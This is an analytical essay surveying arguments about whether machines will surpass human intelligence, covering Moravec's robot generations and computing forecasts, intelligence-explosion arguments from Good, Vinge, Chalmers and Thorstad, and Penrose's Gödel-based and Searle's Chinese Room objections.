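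Moravec, in *The Universal Robot*, illustrated the differences between generations of robots with one making beef Stroganoff. A first-generation robot bangs its elbow on a cabinet while chopping, and keeps doing so until its owner moves it or the software company sends a fix. A second-generation robot has alternatives at each step, such as chopping with the other hand, and rates how desirable each one is. Every collision lowers the rating of the action that led to it, so after enough collisions the robot switches hands. A third-generation robot makes these mistakes in a simulation of the kitchen before it starts cooking, and then makes the dish correctly.

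The fourth generation adds a reasoning program that can query the simulation. *The Age of Robots* gives an example in which someone tells a robot that water is running in the bathtub. The robot adds the flow to its model of the unseen bath, finds that the bath will overflow, and goes to turn off the tap.

Each generation of robots would take over work that large factory computers had done for the previous one. Around 2000, factory supercomputers of about 100,000 MIPS would do the learning for first-generation robots, which would carry only the fixed results of that learning. By 2010 the robots could learn for themselves, and the factory machines, at 3 million MIPS, would simulate robots at work to screen their training programs. By 2020 the simulator would fit inside the robot, and the factory machines, at 100 million MIPS, would work out elaborate plans, such as how to assemble another robot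 from its design file. Later, the robots would do this planning themselves. If this pattern continued, a bigger computer would always be doing what the robots couldn't do yet, even when the robots reached human level.

In 1993, Moravec oddly gave his fourth-generation, human-class robot less than a third of the 10 million MIPS he still estimated for the human brain. By 2000, he had raised the robot's figure to match his new estimate for the brain. He may have thought in 1993 that reasoning would need little computing power. He expected the AI industry to have perfected reasoning separately by the time of the fourth generation, because its programs already matched people in some areas and would run on computers a million times faster forty years later.

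In Moravec's plan, no machine is ever just equal to a person, because by the time robots see and move as well as we do, they already reason much better. *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, his 1995 version of the plan, predicts that robots will surpass humanity "in mind and body" in about fifty years. The plan began badly, since the domestic robots people were buying in 2010 could vacuum floors but not cook.

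### Machines that design better machines

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec wrote that a fourth-generation robot could accept very general orders, such as "make a smarter robot". He expected automated research to produce better "robot researchers" as well as new consumer goods. Moravec (2000) likewise thought that steady engineering effort could produce robots of exponentially growing complexity, especially as engineers handed more of the search for designs to increasingly powerful machines.

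Something like this had already happened on a small scale. During the 1980s, as Moravec recounted, workstations replaced the drafting boards of computer designers, who automated more and more of their work. The time needed to bring a new generation of computers to market fell from two years to less than nine months. The doubling time for computing power also shortened over roughly the same period, as one would expect if better computers helped people build better computers sooner. But the doubling time lengthened again after 1998 even though design software kept improving, so any feedback was not enough to keep progress accelerating.

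Moravec thought deliberate redesign had a great advantage over natural evolution, because a designer can change what a thing is made of and keep the idea behind it. No animal species could suddenly adopt an iron skeleton, but bridge builders went from stone to iron and kept the arch, and radio engineers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors and kept the same circuit designs.

He did not expect the process to be smooth, however. Even a superintelligence would have to guess when it designed something more complex than itself, and prototypes would reveal only short-term problems. Some designers would make "minor, major and spectacular miscalculations", and those that made big mistakes would die out. This sounds more like sped-up evolution than engineering. A machine trying to build its intellectual superior also may not be able to tell whether it has succeeded.

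### Why competition would keep machines improving

Moravec expected competition to eliminate bad designs, whether or not anyone had foreseen the problem. In *After Life*, he warned that a robot program slow to adapt to a household could lose "the battle for economic survival" to a quicker rival. He expected companies with no human staff by the middle of the twenty-first century, and he thought human voters would tax them heavily to pay for everyone's retirement. Ordinary goods would be too cheap to earn much profit, so these companies would have to keep inventing new products.

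Competition would be harsher in space. *The Age of Robots* describes machine intelligences that have left Earth and its taxes and laws, and are free to rebuild themselves as they like. One that failed to keep up with its neighbours would probably "be eaten", with its materials, energy and useful thoughts put to work for another machine's goals.

Competition will keep the most capable machines improving if a slightly smarter one sometimes earns more than its rivals in research, finance or war. Other machines, such as floor cleaners, will stay as they are, because buyers don't always want more intelligence. As Moravec himself observed, robots can be quite useful without human-scale brainpower, and few people would pay extra for a floor cleaner that could also do mathematics.

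Moravec found that the maximum complexity of organisms tends to rise over natural history, even though most living things stay simple. He explained that simple organisms face many competitors, while the most complex ones have unexplored possibilities. He compared the largest nervous systems at various dates with the memory of large computers since 1940, counting one neuron as one bit. Computer memory grew about as much in each decade as nervous systems had in a hundred million years, or ten million times faster. He admitted that the pairing was arbitrary and that a different one would leave the slope unchanged. The comparison therefore can't show when machines will match us, and a bit of memory is a poor stand-in for a neuron.

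People could also choose to limit the competition. Moravec thought that rapidly growing superintelligence would be "too dangerous for Earth" and expected voters to confine it to space. He therefore believed that laws could hold machines back, at least on Earth and for a time. Competition is a reason to expect that somebody will build superhuman machines if they are possible, but it is a weaker reason wherever people agree not to build them.

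### Does more computing bring more ability?

Moravec's best evidence was that robots had gained abilities in step with their computers' speed. He wrote that at 1 MIPS, a vision program could follow a white line. At 10 MIPS it could track complicated grey patches, as cruise missiles did, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. At 1,000 MIPS it would have a rough sense of three-dimensional space, and at 10,000 MIPS it could pick objects out of clutter. Researchers had already had 10-MIPS machines pick objects out of clutter, but each answer took about an hour.

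All these examples come from below the human level. In Moravec's data, only chess reaches the top of the human range. Programs climbed from a rating of about 800 in 1956, which he labelled "infant", to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they explored grew ten-million-fold. That is about 23 doublings, with a gain of roughly 80 rating points per doubling. Moravec also credited a handful of good ideas and large stores of opening moves, so computing power doesn't account for the whole gain. The gain per doubling stayed about the same all the way from poor amateurs to the world champion. The best programs now play far above any person.

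Chess is an unusually easy case, though. The rules are complete, and a program can try out any number of moves without touching a board. Extra speed helps much less when a program lacks a fact about the world or a new idea. McCarthy argued in the 1970s that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that AI still needed theoretical breakthroughs, which Moravec remembered him putting at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". If McCarthy was right, computers could become a million times as powerful as the brain and gain very little ability until somebody made those breakthroughs.

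Moravec conceded some of this to Hanson in their 1998 exchange. He said other bottlenecks would appear if someone gave a few researchers 100 teraops of computing overnight. That is 10^14 operations per second, the same figure he gave for the brain.

Once a program matches people, cheap computing guarantees that later hardware will run it faster, but not that the program will have better ideas. Self-improvement is supposed to solve this problem, because machines that are good enough at AI research would come up with the missing ideas themselves.

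### Good, Vinge and Chalmers on self-improvement

I. J. Good published the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would be better at it than any person. The machines it designed could design better ones still, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

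Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His argument shows that an ultraintelligent machine could improve on human designs, but not that each improvement would lead to another as large. He also starts with a machine already far above human level, so his argument can't explain how machines would reach that level. Explaining that requires Moravec's other reasons or similar ones.

Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularized the word "singularity", argued that faster thinking would speed up progress. Animals adapt by natural selection, which is slow. People can imagine the results of an action and reject bad ideas, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that could do this even faster would speed up progress again, and Vinge (1993) saw no reason why this progress would not include creating still more intelligent machines, in even less time. He thought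 that prediction would break down at this point. *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, by Blair, quotes Vinge as saying that Mark Twain could have predicted television, but that a dog never could. If he was right about the limits of prediction, nobody can be very confident that the improvement would continue for long.

The philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument as explicit premises in 2010. He distinguished AI, which is at the human level, from AI+, which is above the most intelligent human, and AI++, which is as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. To get from AI to AI+, he relied on what he called an extendible method, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Programming and machine learning are probably extendible, unlike ordinary human reproduction, since parents can't have cleverer children by trying harder.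 If people reach human-level AI by an extendible method, they should be able to improve that method and build AI+.

Chalmers argued that AI more intelligent than humans (AI+) would lead to AI far more intelligent than humans (AI++). He assumed that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If one machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, it can design a successor about 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. He allowed that "defeaters", such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop, could prevent this.

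Suppose that the first machine is 10% more capable than its human designers, and that each machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself. The tenth machine would be about 2.6 times as capable as the human designers, and the 73rd would be more than a thousand times as capable. Capability would keep growing without limit as long as the gains didn't shrink.

If each gain is instead half the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on), and each builds on the last, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. The machines would keep improving without getting much better than a very clever person.

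Gains can also shrink more slowly. If the first round improves the machines' ability by 10%, and each later gain is 10% divided by the round number (5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), ability grows without limit but takes more than 600 rounds to double. So shrinking gains don't prove that there is a ceiling, and even without one, progress may be too slow to be dramatic.

Growth also depends on how long each round takes. If every round takes a year, constant gains of 10% produce exponential growth. If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. No physical process can complete infinitely many rounds, so real growth would eventually have to depart from the formula, possibly after very large gains.

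All of this assumes that "10% more intelligent" means something, but no existing scale of intelligence has a natural zero, as scales of length and weight do. Chalmers tried to avoid the problem by basing his argument on any capacity that helps to increase itself, such as skill at designing AI systems, provided that other abilities rise along with it. That is an improvement, but it is still unclear how to measure the skill.

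Even in the example that levels off, machines end up about 20% above the human designers. If each gain were half the previous one, Good's intelligence explosion would not happen, but human intelligence would still not be an upper limit.

### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputed the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argued that it rests on implausible assumptions about growth, and he gave several reasons to expect growth to slow. He also thought that such an extraordinary claim needed unusually good evidence, and that Chalmers and Bostrom had not provided such evidence.

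One reason progress might slow is that good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving exponentially only because the industry kept hiring more researchers. If AI research is similar, an AI that is 10% better at research may well build a successor that is less than 10% better.

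However, the chip figures are less damaging than they look. The eighteenfold increase in researchers was spread over about forty years and roughly twenty doublings, so each doubling needed only about 15% more researchers. Human researchers are slow to train, and their number doesn't rise when chips improve. If machines did the research, each doubling of computing power could let the same budget run twice as many of them, far more than the 15% increase needed to keep up with the growing difficulty. This calculation assumes that research consists entirely of thinking and that twice as many machine researchers get twice as much done, both of which are doubtful.

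Thorstad also pointed to bottlenecks. A process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest essential part allows. If machines did 90% of AI research instantly and the other 10% took as long as before, the whole would go only ten times faster. Designing a new chip is mostly thinking, but building the factory for it takes physical work. A defender can answer that clever machines would work on the bottlenecks first, and that much AI progress comes from better programs, which need no new factory. These are good answers to the claim that self-improvement can't start. They are weaker against the claim that it will run at the pace of experiments and construction, since more intelligence can't eliminate every delay.

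He also objects that in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other fields, exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. Moravec's chess data fit this pattern, with a gain of roughly 80 points for each doubling of computing power. This looks like sharply diminishing returns, since each 80-point gain takes twice as much computing as the last.

Whether the returns to computing are diminishing depends on the scale used to measure them. A player rated 80 points above an opponent can expect to score about 61% against them, whether they are beginners or champions. So each doubling of computing gives the new machine the same advantage over the one before it, and after ten doublings the newest machine would score about 99% against the original. Thorstad is right that each extra rating point takes more computing than the last. But it doesn't follow that the extra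 points are worth less, and in a contest a slightly better machine may take most of the winnings.

Chalmers defended proportionality more directly. He pointed out that the difference between Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing's designs led to the computer, while the average person's lead to nothing much. If anything, he thought, a 10% gain in intelligence might bring more than a 10% gain in what the designer could produce. The example is weak because Turing worked when the basic ideas of computing were still undiscovered, and an equally gifted person in the same field today would probably find less. It also compares people within the human range, but the premise has to hold far above that range.

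In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky noted that the line from apes to humans gained a great deal of ability without needing longer and longer stretches of evolution for each gain. He took this as a sign that further gains in intelligence were not getting much harder as brains approached our level. As he discussed, our history may be unrepresentative, because only a species whose intelligence kept growing would be around to ask the question. Human brains also didn't design their successors. Evolution improved them, and it didn't get better at doing so as they got cleverer.

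Thorstad's objections make a quick intelligence explosion to thousands of times the human level much less certain than Good supposed. They give much less reason to think that growth would stop at the human level, because ideas get harder to find gradually, with no obvious jump in difficulty at the level of human researchers.

### Is AI speeding up AI research yet?

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold speed-up due to AI, in the system card (a safety document) published with its model Claude Opus 5.5. AI can do a large part of the work on a research project without doubling the project's speed. To double the speed, AI tools have to halve the total time, which includes the time people spend checking the results. A tool that instantly does 40% of the work makes the project only about 1.7 times faster.

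The finding is evidence that an intelligence explosion has not already begun, though it is compatible with a smaller speed-up. Anthropic was assessing its own work, and it is hard to know how fast the research would have gone without the tools.

A twofold speed-up wouldn't settle the argument either. If AI made research twice as fast and the speed-up then stayed at that level, the same progress would take half the time, but there would be no explosion. For proportionality to hold, each new generation of machines must add to the speed-up, so the better test is whether the speed-up grows from one model to the next. Good's argument also starts from a machine that surpasses people at the whole job of designing machines, so a model that helps human researchers with parts of that job tests a weaker version of his claim.

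## Is there something in human thought that no computer could match?

Moravec's reasons for expecting machines to pass the human level all assume that a computer could reach that level. Penrose denied that it could. If human thinking contains something that no computation can reproduce, neither faster chips nor self-improving programs will supply it.

In his review of *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books, he described three positions that a reasonable person might hold:

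1. Thinking is computation. Anything that carries out the right computation has the conscious experience that goes with it, whether it consists of neurons, transistors or cogs and wheels. Penrose called this view "strong AI".
2. Computation can imitate thinking without producing consciousness. The brain is a physical system, so a program could in principle calculate what it will do and control a robot just as a person would, but the robot would feel and understand nothing. Penrose associated this view with the Berkeley philosopher John Searle.
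3. Computation can't even imitate thinking, because consciousness depends on physical processes whose results no computer can calculate. Penrose held this view himself.

Moravec took strong AI for granted. Among the views of Moravec, Searle and Penrose, only Penrose's limits what computers can do. Penrose wrote that if Searle was right, computers would eventually do better than people, conceivably within the forty years Moravec predicted, and "insentient robots" might then rule the planet.

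Penrose's view rests on respectable mathematics. Some questions have definite answers that no single program can always find. Turing proved in the 1930s, for instance, that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Penrose thought that human understanding was beyond computation in a similar way, and that he could prove it.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

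Penrose (1996) recalled that he had believed something close to strong AI until he learned the details of Gödel's theorem as a graduate student at Cambridge in 1952–53. He had also worried that some mathematical truths might be beyond human reason. The theorem convinced him that reason could always get beyond a fixed set of rules, as long as the rules were trustworthy.

The theorem, which Kurt Gödel published in 1931, is about formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms, together with rules for deriving further statements that are so exact that a computer can check every step. Logicians can recast any program that turns out mathematical statements as a formal system, so a limit on formal systems is also a limit on programs. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. The argument then goes:

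1. Take any consistent formal system F that includes ordinary arithmetic.
2. Gödel showed how to construct a statement about whole numbers, G(F), that is true exactly when F has no proof of G(F).
3. Suppose F did prove G(F). Checking a proof is only arithmetic, so F could also prove that this proof exists. That amounts to proving that G(F) is false, which would make F inconsistent. So F has no proof of G(F).
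4. G(F) is therefore true.
5. A mathematician who follows these steps can see that G(F) is true, though F cannot prove it. So the mathematician is not F.
6. F could have been any such system. So no formal system, and no computer program, captures everything that mathematicians can see to be true.

The first four steps are Gödel's, and logicians accept them. The philosopher John Lucas drew a conclusion like Penrose's in 1961. Penrose defended his own in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and at greater length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The journal *PSYCHE* published nine commentaries on the second book, along with his reply.

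### Can the mathematician know that F is consistent?

The fifth step works only if the mathematician knows that F is consistent. Chalmers (1995) pointed out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that F can prove the statement "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true". F cannot prove that it is consistent, so the mathematician's only advantage over F would be knowing that it is.

Mathematicians have good reasons to think that the systems in logic textbooks are consistent. But the argument has to work for the system that captures everything a human mathematician could ever work out. If such a system exists, it may be as complicated as a brain, and too complicated for anyone to see that it never leads to a contradiction. Gödel's theorem itself implies that if a mathematician's reasoning is equivalent to a consistent system F, she cannot use that reasoning to establish that F is consistent, just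 as a machine running F cannot.

Penrose knew about this reply, and in *Shadows of the Mind* he drew a more careful conclusion than the sixth step above. He concluded that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound algorithm", where "sound" means that it yields only truths. Chalmers agreed with that. But mathematicians could still be using a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound, and Penrose needed to rule this out.

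Penrose first argued that people could check their own system one piece at a time. They would surely see that each axiom was true, and they would hardly rely on rules of inference they found dubious. Chalmers replied that a program simulating a brain takes in a statement and produces a yes or a no, without necessarily containing explicit axioms and rules. Logicians can convert the program into axioms and rules, but a single rule might then be about as complicated as the whole brain process, and nobody could judge it by inspection.

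Brain scientists might one day discover which program a person's brain runs. Chalmers thought this wouldn't help Penrose either, because the person would be relying on outside evidence. Gödel's theorem limits what the program can prove on its own, but it doesn't stop the program from learning about itself from a brain scan.

Penrose granted that an unknowable algorithm was logically possible, but he found it implausible that evolution would have produced one. Such an algorithm would have to handle mathematics beyond the standard axioms of set theory, which was no use to our remote ancestors. He argued that natural selection must instead have favoured a general ability to understand, and that this ability was non-computational. But the evolutionary argument gives no reason to think the ability was non-computational, since a general computational ability could just as well extend to advanced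 mathematics.

He also argued that even if nobody could read the program of a finished robot mathematician, its builders would know the learning procedures that produced it and could work out the formal system from those. This does little to support his argument, because knowing how a system learned is different from knowing that its conclusions are true. The developers of today's neural networks know their training procedures in detail, but they still cannot tell from this which of a network's answers are correct.

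### Penrose's second argument

Penrose complained in 1996 that only Chalmers had addressed the central new argument of his book. That argument does not depend on whether anyone could inspect the formal system F and find it sound. Suppose that F captures every method of proof that people can use, or "I am F" for short. My methods of proof are sound, so if I am F, then F is sound. Let F′ be F with the statement "I am F" added. On my supposition F′ is sound too, so its Gödel sentence, G(F′), is true, and F′ cannot prove it. But I have just worked out that G(F′) is true by assuming that I am F, and F′ is supposed to contain everything I can work out on that assumption. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

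Chalmers found this argument much better than the earlier one and could see no obvious flaw. He eventually decided that the mistake was the assumption that I know my own methods are sound. Following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, another of the commentators, he showed that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself. The contradiction arises when any reasoner that is certain it is never wrong considers the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". If it believed the sentence, it would be wrong. Since it is certain that it is never wrong, it concludes that it does not believe the sentence. But that is what the sentence states, so it now believes the sentence after all. This happens whether or not the reasoner is a computer, so Penrose may have been wrong to blame the assumption that it is one.

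Penrose answered that a reasoner could avoid the contradiction by claiming certainty only about statements that a particular computation never stops. "I do not believe this sentence" is not such a statement unless the reasoner is a computer. So a non-computational reasoner could trust itself about such statements without contradiction.

This answer shows that such a reasoner is possible, but Penrose needed to show that human mathematicians are such reasoners. Anyone who doubts that people can be certain they never make mistakes, even about this narrow class of statements, can still reject his premise.

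### McCarthy's program

McCarthy thought that a program could do everything Penrose did with Gödel's theorem. In a draft review of *The Emperor's New Mind*, McCarthy (1990) remarked that constructing a Gödel sentence takes only one line of LISP, the programming language he invented. He imagined a dialogue in which Penrose asks a program which logical system it uses and promises to name a true sentence that the program can't prove. The program makes Penrose the same offer. Penrose says that he doesn't use a fixed system, and the program turns out not to be tied to one either. It compares his proposal to a contest in which the player who names the larger number wins and the program has to go first. The second player always wins such a contest, whether or not they are better at arithmetic.

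A program can also strengthen its own system by adding the statement that the system is consistent. The new system proves the old Gödel sentence but has a Gödel sentence of its own, so the program can repeat the step. After infinitely many rounds, someone has to specify the later stages with infinite numbers called ordinals, and no program can list all the valid ways of doing so. McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, examined these steps and found it implausible that human thought depends much on them, except in the branch of logic that studies them. Penrose replied that repeated strengthening never gives a mechanical procedure for finding all the truths in question. He was right about that, but nobody has shown that people can find them all either.

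McCarthy suspected that Penrose was denying machines two kinds of reasoning that Penrose himself used. Penrose reasoned about formal systems from the outside, treating them as objects, and he sometimes accepted a conclusion because it was the simplest explanation, ready to withdraw it later. McCarthy saw no reason why a program couldn't do both. He noted that Natarajan Shankar had used an interactive theorem-proving program to prove Gödel's theorem in 1986.

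He also sketched how a robot might be aware of itself. Part of its memory would hold sentences about its body, its goals, what it knows and how it came to believe it, and the robot would reason from them. Penrose answered that such definitions do not capture what people mean by awareness or understanding. He argued that he had already shown understanding to be non-computational, so that part of his answer depends on the Gödel argument.

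### Moravec's robot

In *Shadows of the Mind*, a robot mathematician goes mad after its maker confronts it with a Gödel sentence about the procedure that a society of robots uses to certify proofs. Moravec (1995) wrote a sequel to the scene, in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, in which the robot was only pretending to be mad and its maker turns out to be Penrose in a mask. The robot explains that it can accept the sentence as easily as a human can because it runs its own proof system, separate from the society's.

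The robot then offers Penrose a different sentence: "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." If he believes it and it is true, he errs, because that is what it states. If he believes it and it is false, he errs too. He therefore cannot believe it without error, which makes it true. Everyone else can consistently say that it is true, but that does not make them more intelligent than Penrose.

Penrose called this kind of sentence "a travesty" of his argument. He thought it was too close to "this sentence is false", and his argument was about methods of proof that all mathematicians share, not one person's private algorithm. This is a fair objection to the sentence, since G(F) is a precise statement about numbers. But Moravec's robot makes the more general point that failing on a statement constructed around one's own reasoning is not a sign of lesser intelligence.

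The robot also denies that a good reasoner has to be consistent. It cites a geometry program that Herbert Gelernter wrote in the 1950s. Before trying to prove a theorem, the program checked it against numerical measurements of a diagram, and gave up if it failed. Rounding errors sometimes made equal lengths come out unequal, so the diagrams contradicted the axioms, but using them made the program much better at finding proofs. If people also have inconsistent parts that they keep separate, Gödel's theorem does not apply to them as a whole.

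Penrose accepted that mathematicians make mistakes, but thought the mistakes could be corrected. He cited Kempe's failed proof of the four-colour theorem, which supplied an important idea for the successful proof of 1976. He was concerned with what people can see in principle. He warned that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, most of science would collapse with it, but arithmetic can be consistent even if people reason about it inconsistently.

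He then asked how mathematicians, if they were computational, could even approach an ideal beyond computation. A program can approach one by searching for proofs, correcting its mistakes as it finds them, and settling more questions every year, even though it can never settle them all. Human mathematics seems to have progressed in much the same way.

### Searle's Chinese Room

Searle's 1980 argument is about whether a computer understands anything, however well it performs. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in Chinese sentences, and the rules tell him which characters to write in reply, based purely on the shapes of the characters he receives. His replies make an intelligent conversation, but he doesn't understand a word of it. A computer running the same rules would do nothing more than he does. Searle concluded that running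 a program is not enough for understanding.

In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, John Searle denied having said that only neurons could produce a mind. Aeroplanes fly without feathers, but like birds, they need the power to overcome gravity. Similarly, he argued, a conscious machine would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's. A program doesn't gain those powers by imitating the brain, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't end a drought.

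McCarthy thought the best response to Searle's Chinese room argument was the "system answer", which appeared alongside Searle's original paper. On this view, the man in the room is only the hardware, and the knowledge of Chinese belongs to the program he is carrying out, just as one computer may run several programs with different abilities. If he memorised the rules, his head would contain two personalities, and only one of them would know Chinese.

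Moravec thought the story misleads people about how big the system would be. In *Letter re. "Hello, HAL"* (Moravec, 1999), he estimated that each second of really intelligent conversation might take the man 50,000 years of rote work and billions of scratch notes. The man would be a small part of an enormous paper machine, and the understanding would be in the changing pattern of symbols on the paper, so his ignorance of Chinese would matter no more than a single neuron's.

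By Moravec's usual figures, 50,000 years is too short. A man who carried out one instruction a second without rest would get through about 1.6 trillion in that time. Moravec's figure for one second of the whole brain's work is 100 trillion, which would take him about three million years. Perhaps Moravec assumed that conversation uses only a small part of the brain. McCarthy had guessed that the man would be between a hundred and a million times slower than a normal speaker. Even at a million times slower, he would need only about twelve days for each second of normal speech. The gap between the two estimates fits Moravec and McCarthy's older disagreement about whether AI lacked ideas or computing power.

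Searle could reply that the man still understands nothing after 50,000 years. That is true, but the argument also depends on readers feeling sure that nothing else in the room understands Chinese. They may feel sure when they imagine a man with a book, but they have much less reason to trust that feeling about a machine with billions of parts that works for thousands of years on each remark.

In a longer letter the same year, *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil* (Moravec, 1999), Moravec tried to explain where inner experience comes from. People attribute beliefs and feelings to one another, and a machine that could do the same could also attribute them to itself, whatever any observer thought. Moravec took this self-attribution to be the source of the machine's inner life. This might explain why a machine would insist that it was conscious, but not why it would feel anything,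 since a program could presumably store the sentence "I am in pain" without being in pain.

Searle's account also had a gap. The biologist John Maynard Smith, whose article Searle's letter answered, asked what consciousness depends on if it depends neither on the material of the brain's units nor on how they are arranged. Searle's phrase "causal powers equivalent to the brain's" explains little until someone specifies those powers.

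None of this affects how capable machines could become. Searle wrote in the same letter that we should in principle be able to build computers that outperform people at many activities, and he called the brain "a fairly primitive device" for coping with the life of hunter-gatherers. In another draft review, McCarthy (1990) noted that the Chinese Room argument restricts what counts as intelligence, not what programs can do. Although a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, a simulated chess player can win real games and a simulated mathematician can produce real proofs.

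Someone who reserves "intelligence" for conscious beings could accept Searle's argument and say that no program will ever be more intelligent than a person. But Moravec's human equivalence concerns what a machine can do, and by that standard a machine that isn't conscious could still surpass us.

### What limit would Penrose's argument set?

Penrose's argument, if sound, does limit what computers can do. The philosopher Owen Flanagan, reviewing *Shadows of the Mind* for the London Review of Books, explained that on Penrose's view no computer could even mimic the way a human brain turns inputs into outputs. Penrose expected that sensitive enough questioning would usually expose a computer's lack of understanding. He cited a set of chess problems from the 1990s that separated people from computers almost completely. Some were easy for people and hard for computers, and others were the reverse.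 This was evidence about the chess programs of the time, but it couldn't show what later programs would be unable to do. Computers' successes in mathematics count against his prediction about questioning, but they don't affect his logical argument.

Neal (1990), in *Re: Another letter to the New York Review*, a message to an internet discussion group, suggested a test of Penrose's claim that human thought can do something non-computable. The test uses the word problem for semigroups, which asks whether a given set of substitution rules can turn one string of letters into another. No program can answer correctly in every case. Suppose Penrose announced that he could solve it, people sent him harder and harder cases, and he always turned out to be right. Neal thought it would then be reasonable to conclude that Penrose could do something non-computable, and that the laws of physics must allow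 it. No mathematician has ever done this, and people solve some cases and get stuck on others, as programs do.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that outward behaviour could never settle the matter, because a person says only a finite amount in a lifetime, and some program could produce exactly that output. Penrose replied that by this reasoning no observation could support any physical theory. He added that a table of ready-made answers to every possible conversation would be impossibly large, and that whoever filled it in would need real understanding to get the mathematics right. Penrose's argument is stronger, because a finite record can make a theory likely without proving it, and Neal's test would give him evidence of that kind.

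Even if the Gödelian argument is sound, it might not apply to most abilities. McCarthy pointed out that Gödel sentences are exotic, and that a program confined to one fixed system of axioms would be good enough for most conventional mathematics. Penrose believed that people use the same non-computational understanding whenever they think consciously, but he admitted in 1996 that he had been able to argue for this only in the case of understanding, and his proofs concern mathematical understanding. A computer could lack that understanding and still outdo people at engineering, strategy or business.

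Penrose also needed physics to contain something that computers cannot calculate. In a summary of *The Emperor's New Mind*, he suggested looking for this in the gap between quantum physics, which describes very small things, and classical physics, which describes large ones. A quantum system can be in a combination of several states at once, and he proposed that gravity makes it settle into one of them. He thought that the outcome might be non-computable, and that this process happens in the microtubules inside neurons. He acknowledged that the full theory had "yet to be discovered", and that it was "a fundamental problem" how a delicate quantum state could spread from one neuron to the next. Chalmers added that even if the physics were right, it would be no clearer why quantum processes in microtubules should produce consciousness than why computations should.

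The Gödel argument also rules out more than computers. Turing described imaginary "oracle" machines that can answer some questions no computer can, and the same reasoning would show that mathematicians are not oracle machines either. Penrose accepted this and concluded that the missing theory must go beyond oracles as well, and that understanding is "something very mysterious". Since the argument excludes one exact description of a mathematician after another, it seems at least as likely that one of its premises is mistaken, such as the premise that mathematicians can know their own reasoning is sound.

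Even if Penrose is entirely right, he has excluded only "a computer constructed according to principles that we understand today". He wrote that an adequate imitation of a conscious brain would have to use the same physical action that the brain uses. Today's quantum computers would not be enough, because an ordinary computer can calculate anything they can, given enough time. But brains are physical objects, so on his view some physical objects already do what computers cannot. Engineers who understood how brains do this might build other objects that do it too, perhaps larger and faster ones, and he gave no reason why the human brain should be the best of them. Moravec's graph of computer prices would not help predict when such a machine could be built, because its builders would first have to discover the missing physics.

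## How did researchers receive the idea in the late 1980s and 1990s?

Penrose was unusual among Moravec's critics in arguing that no computer could ever match a person. Most reviewers of *Mind Children* and its 1998 sequel, *Robot*, left that question open or accepted for the sake of argument that a computer could. They disputed how much of the books was science, how soon such machines would arrive, whether they would be conscious, and whether anybody should want them.

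Moravec remembered the reviews as mostly kind. In *The Reference Library*, his book column for the science-fiction magazine *Analog*, Easton (1999) quoted Moravec's recollection that "an angry few" had used words like "horrific", "nightmare" and "immoral", and that at least one reviewer had been too irate to publish.

Moravec's *Mind Children* got a good deal of attention for a roboticist's first book. According to his list, *Book Reviews of Mind Children*, The Washington Post, The New York Times and The New Yorker all reviewed it within twelve weeks. It appeared in German and Spanish in 1990, in Japanese in 1991, and in French and Portuguese in 1992. The Post's reviewer taught at Dartmouth and The New Yorker's was a poet and novelist, so their reviews are good evidence of what educated outsiders thought. There is less evidence of researchers' views, and it consists mostly of letters, essays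 and interviews.

### McCarthy's advice to the publisher

McCarthy's report for Harvard University Press, written at the end of 1986, is the earliest reaction from a leading AI researcher. He advised the press to publish the book. He wrote that it had many ideas readers would find interesting, and that he expected most readers, like him, to find some convincing and others not.

McCarthy wanted Moravec to be franker about his wishful thinking. He also found Moravec's forecasts of computing power too familiar to be interesting, and in the notes he kept with his *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, he called them "rather dull, though not inaccurate". Critics spent the next decade arguing about these forecasts, but McCarthy could accept them calmly because he still thought AI needed new ideas more than fast computers.

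McCarthy also sent a list of corrections, noting that Moravec had misspelled von Neumann and had treated all problems in a class computer scientists call NP as equivalent, when only the hardest are. He liked the material on skyhooks (giant cables for lifting things into orbit) but couldn't see how it related to the rest, and he suggested expanding the chapter on personal identity.

McCarthy did not object anywhere in the report to the thesis that machines would surpass people. This isn't quite an endorsement, since a publisher's referee has to judge only whether a book is worth printing. But he told the publisher that one paragraph on computational complexity would irritate readers, so he would probably have said so if he had thought the central claim was foolish.

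### Was it science or science fiction?

Penrose (1990), in *Matter Over Mind*, made the same complaint as McCarthy at greater length and in public. One of his examples was Moravec's proposal that future computers might run the laws of physics backwards, recover every detail of the past and bring the dead back to life. Penrose called this "a total misconception", because nobody could ever know the present state of the world accurately enough. He would not have objected to such passages if Moravec had presented them as science fiction.

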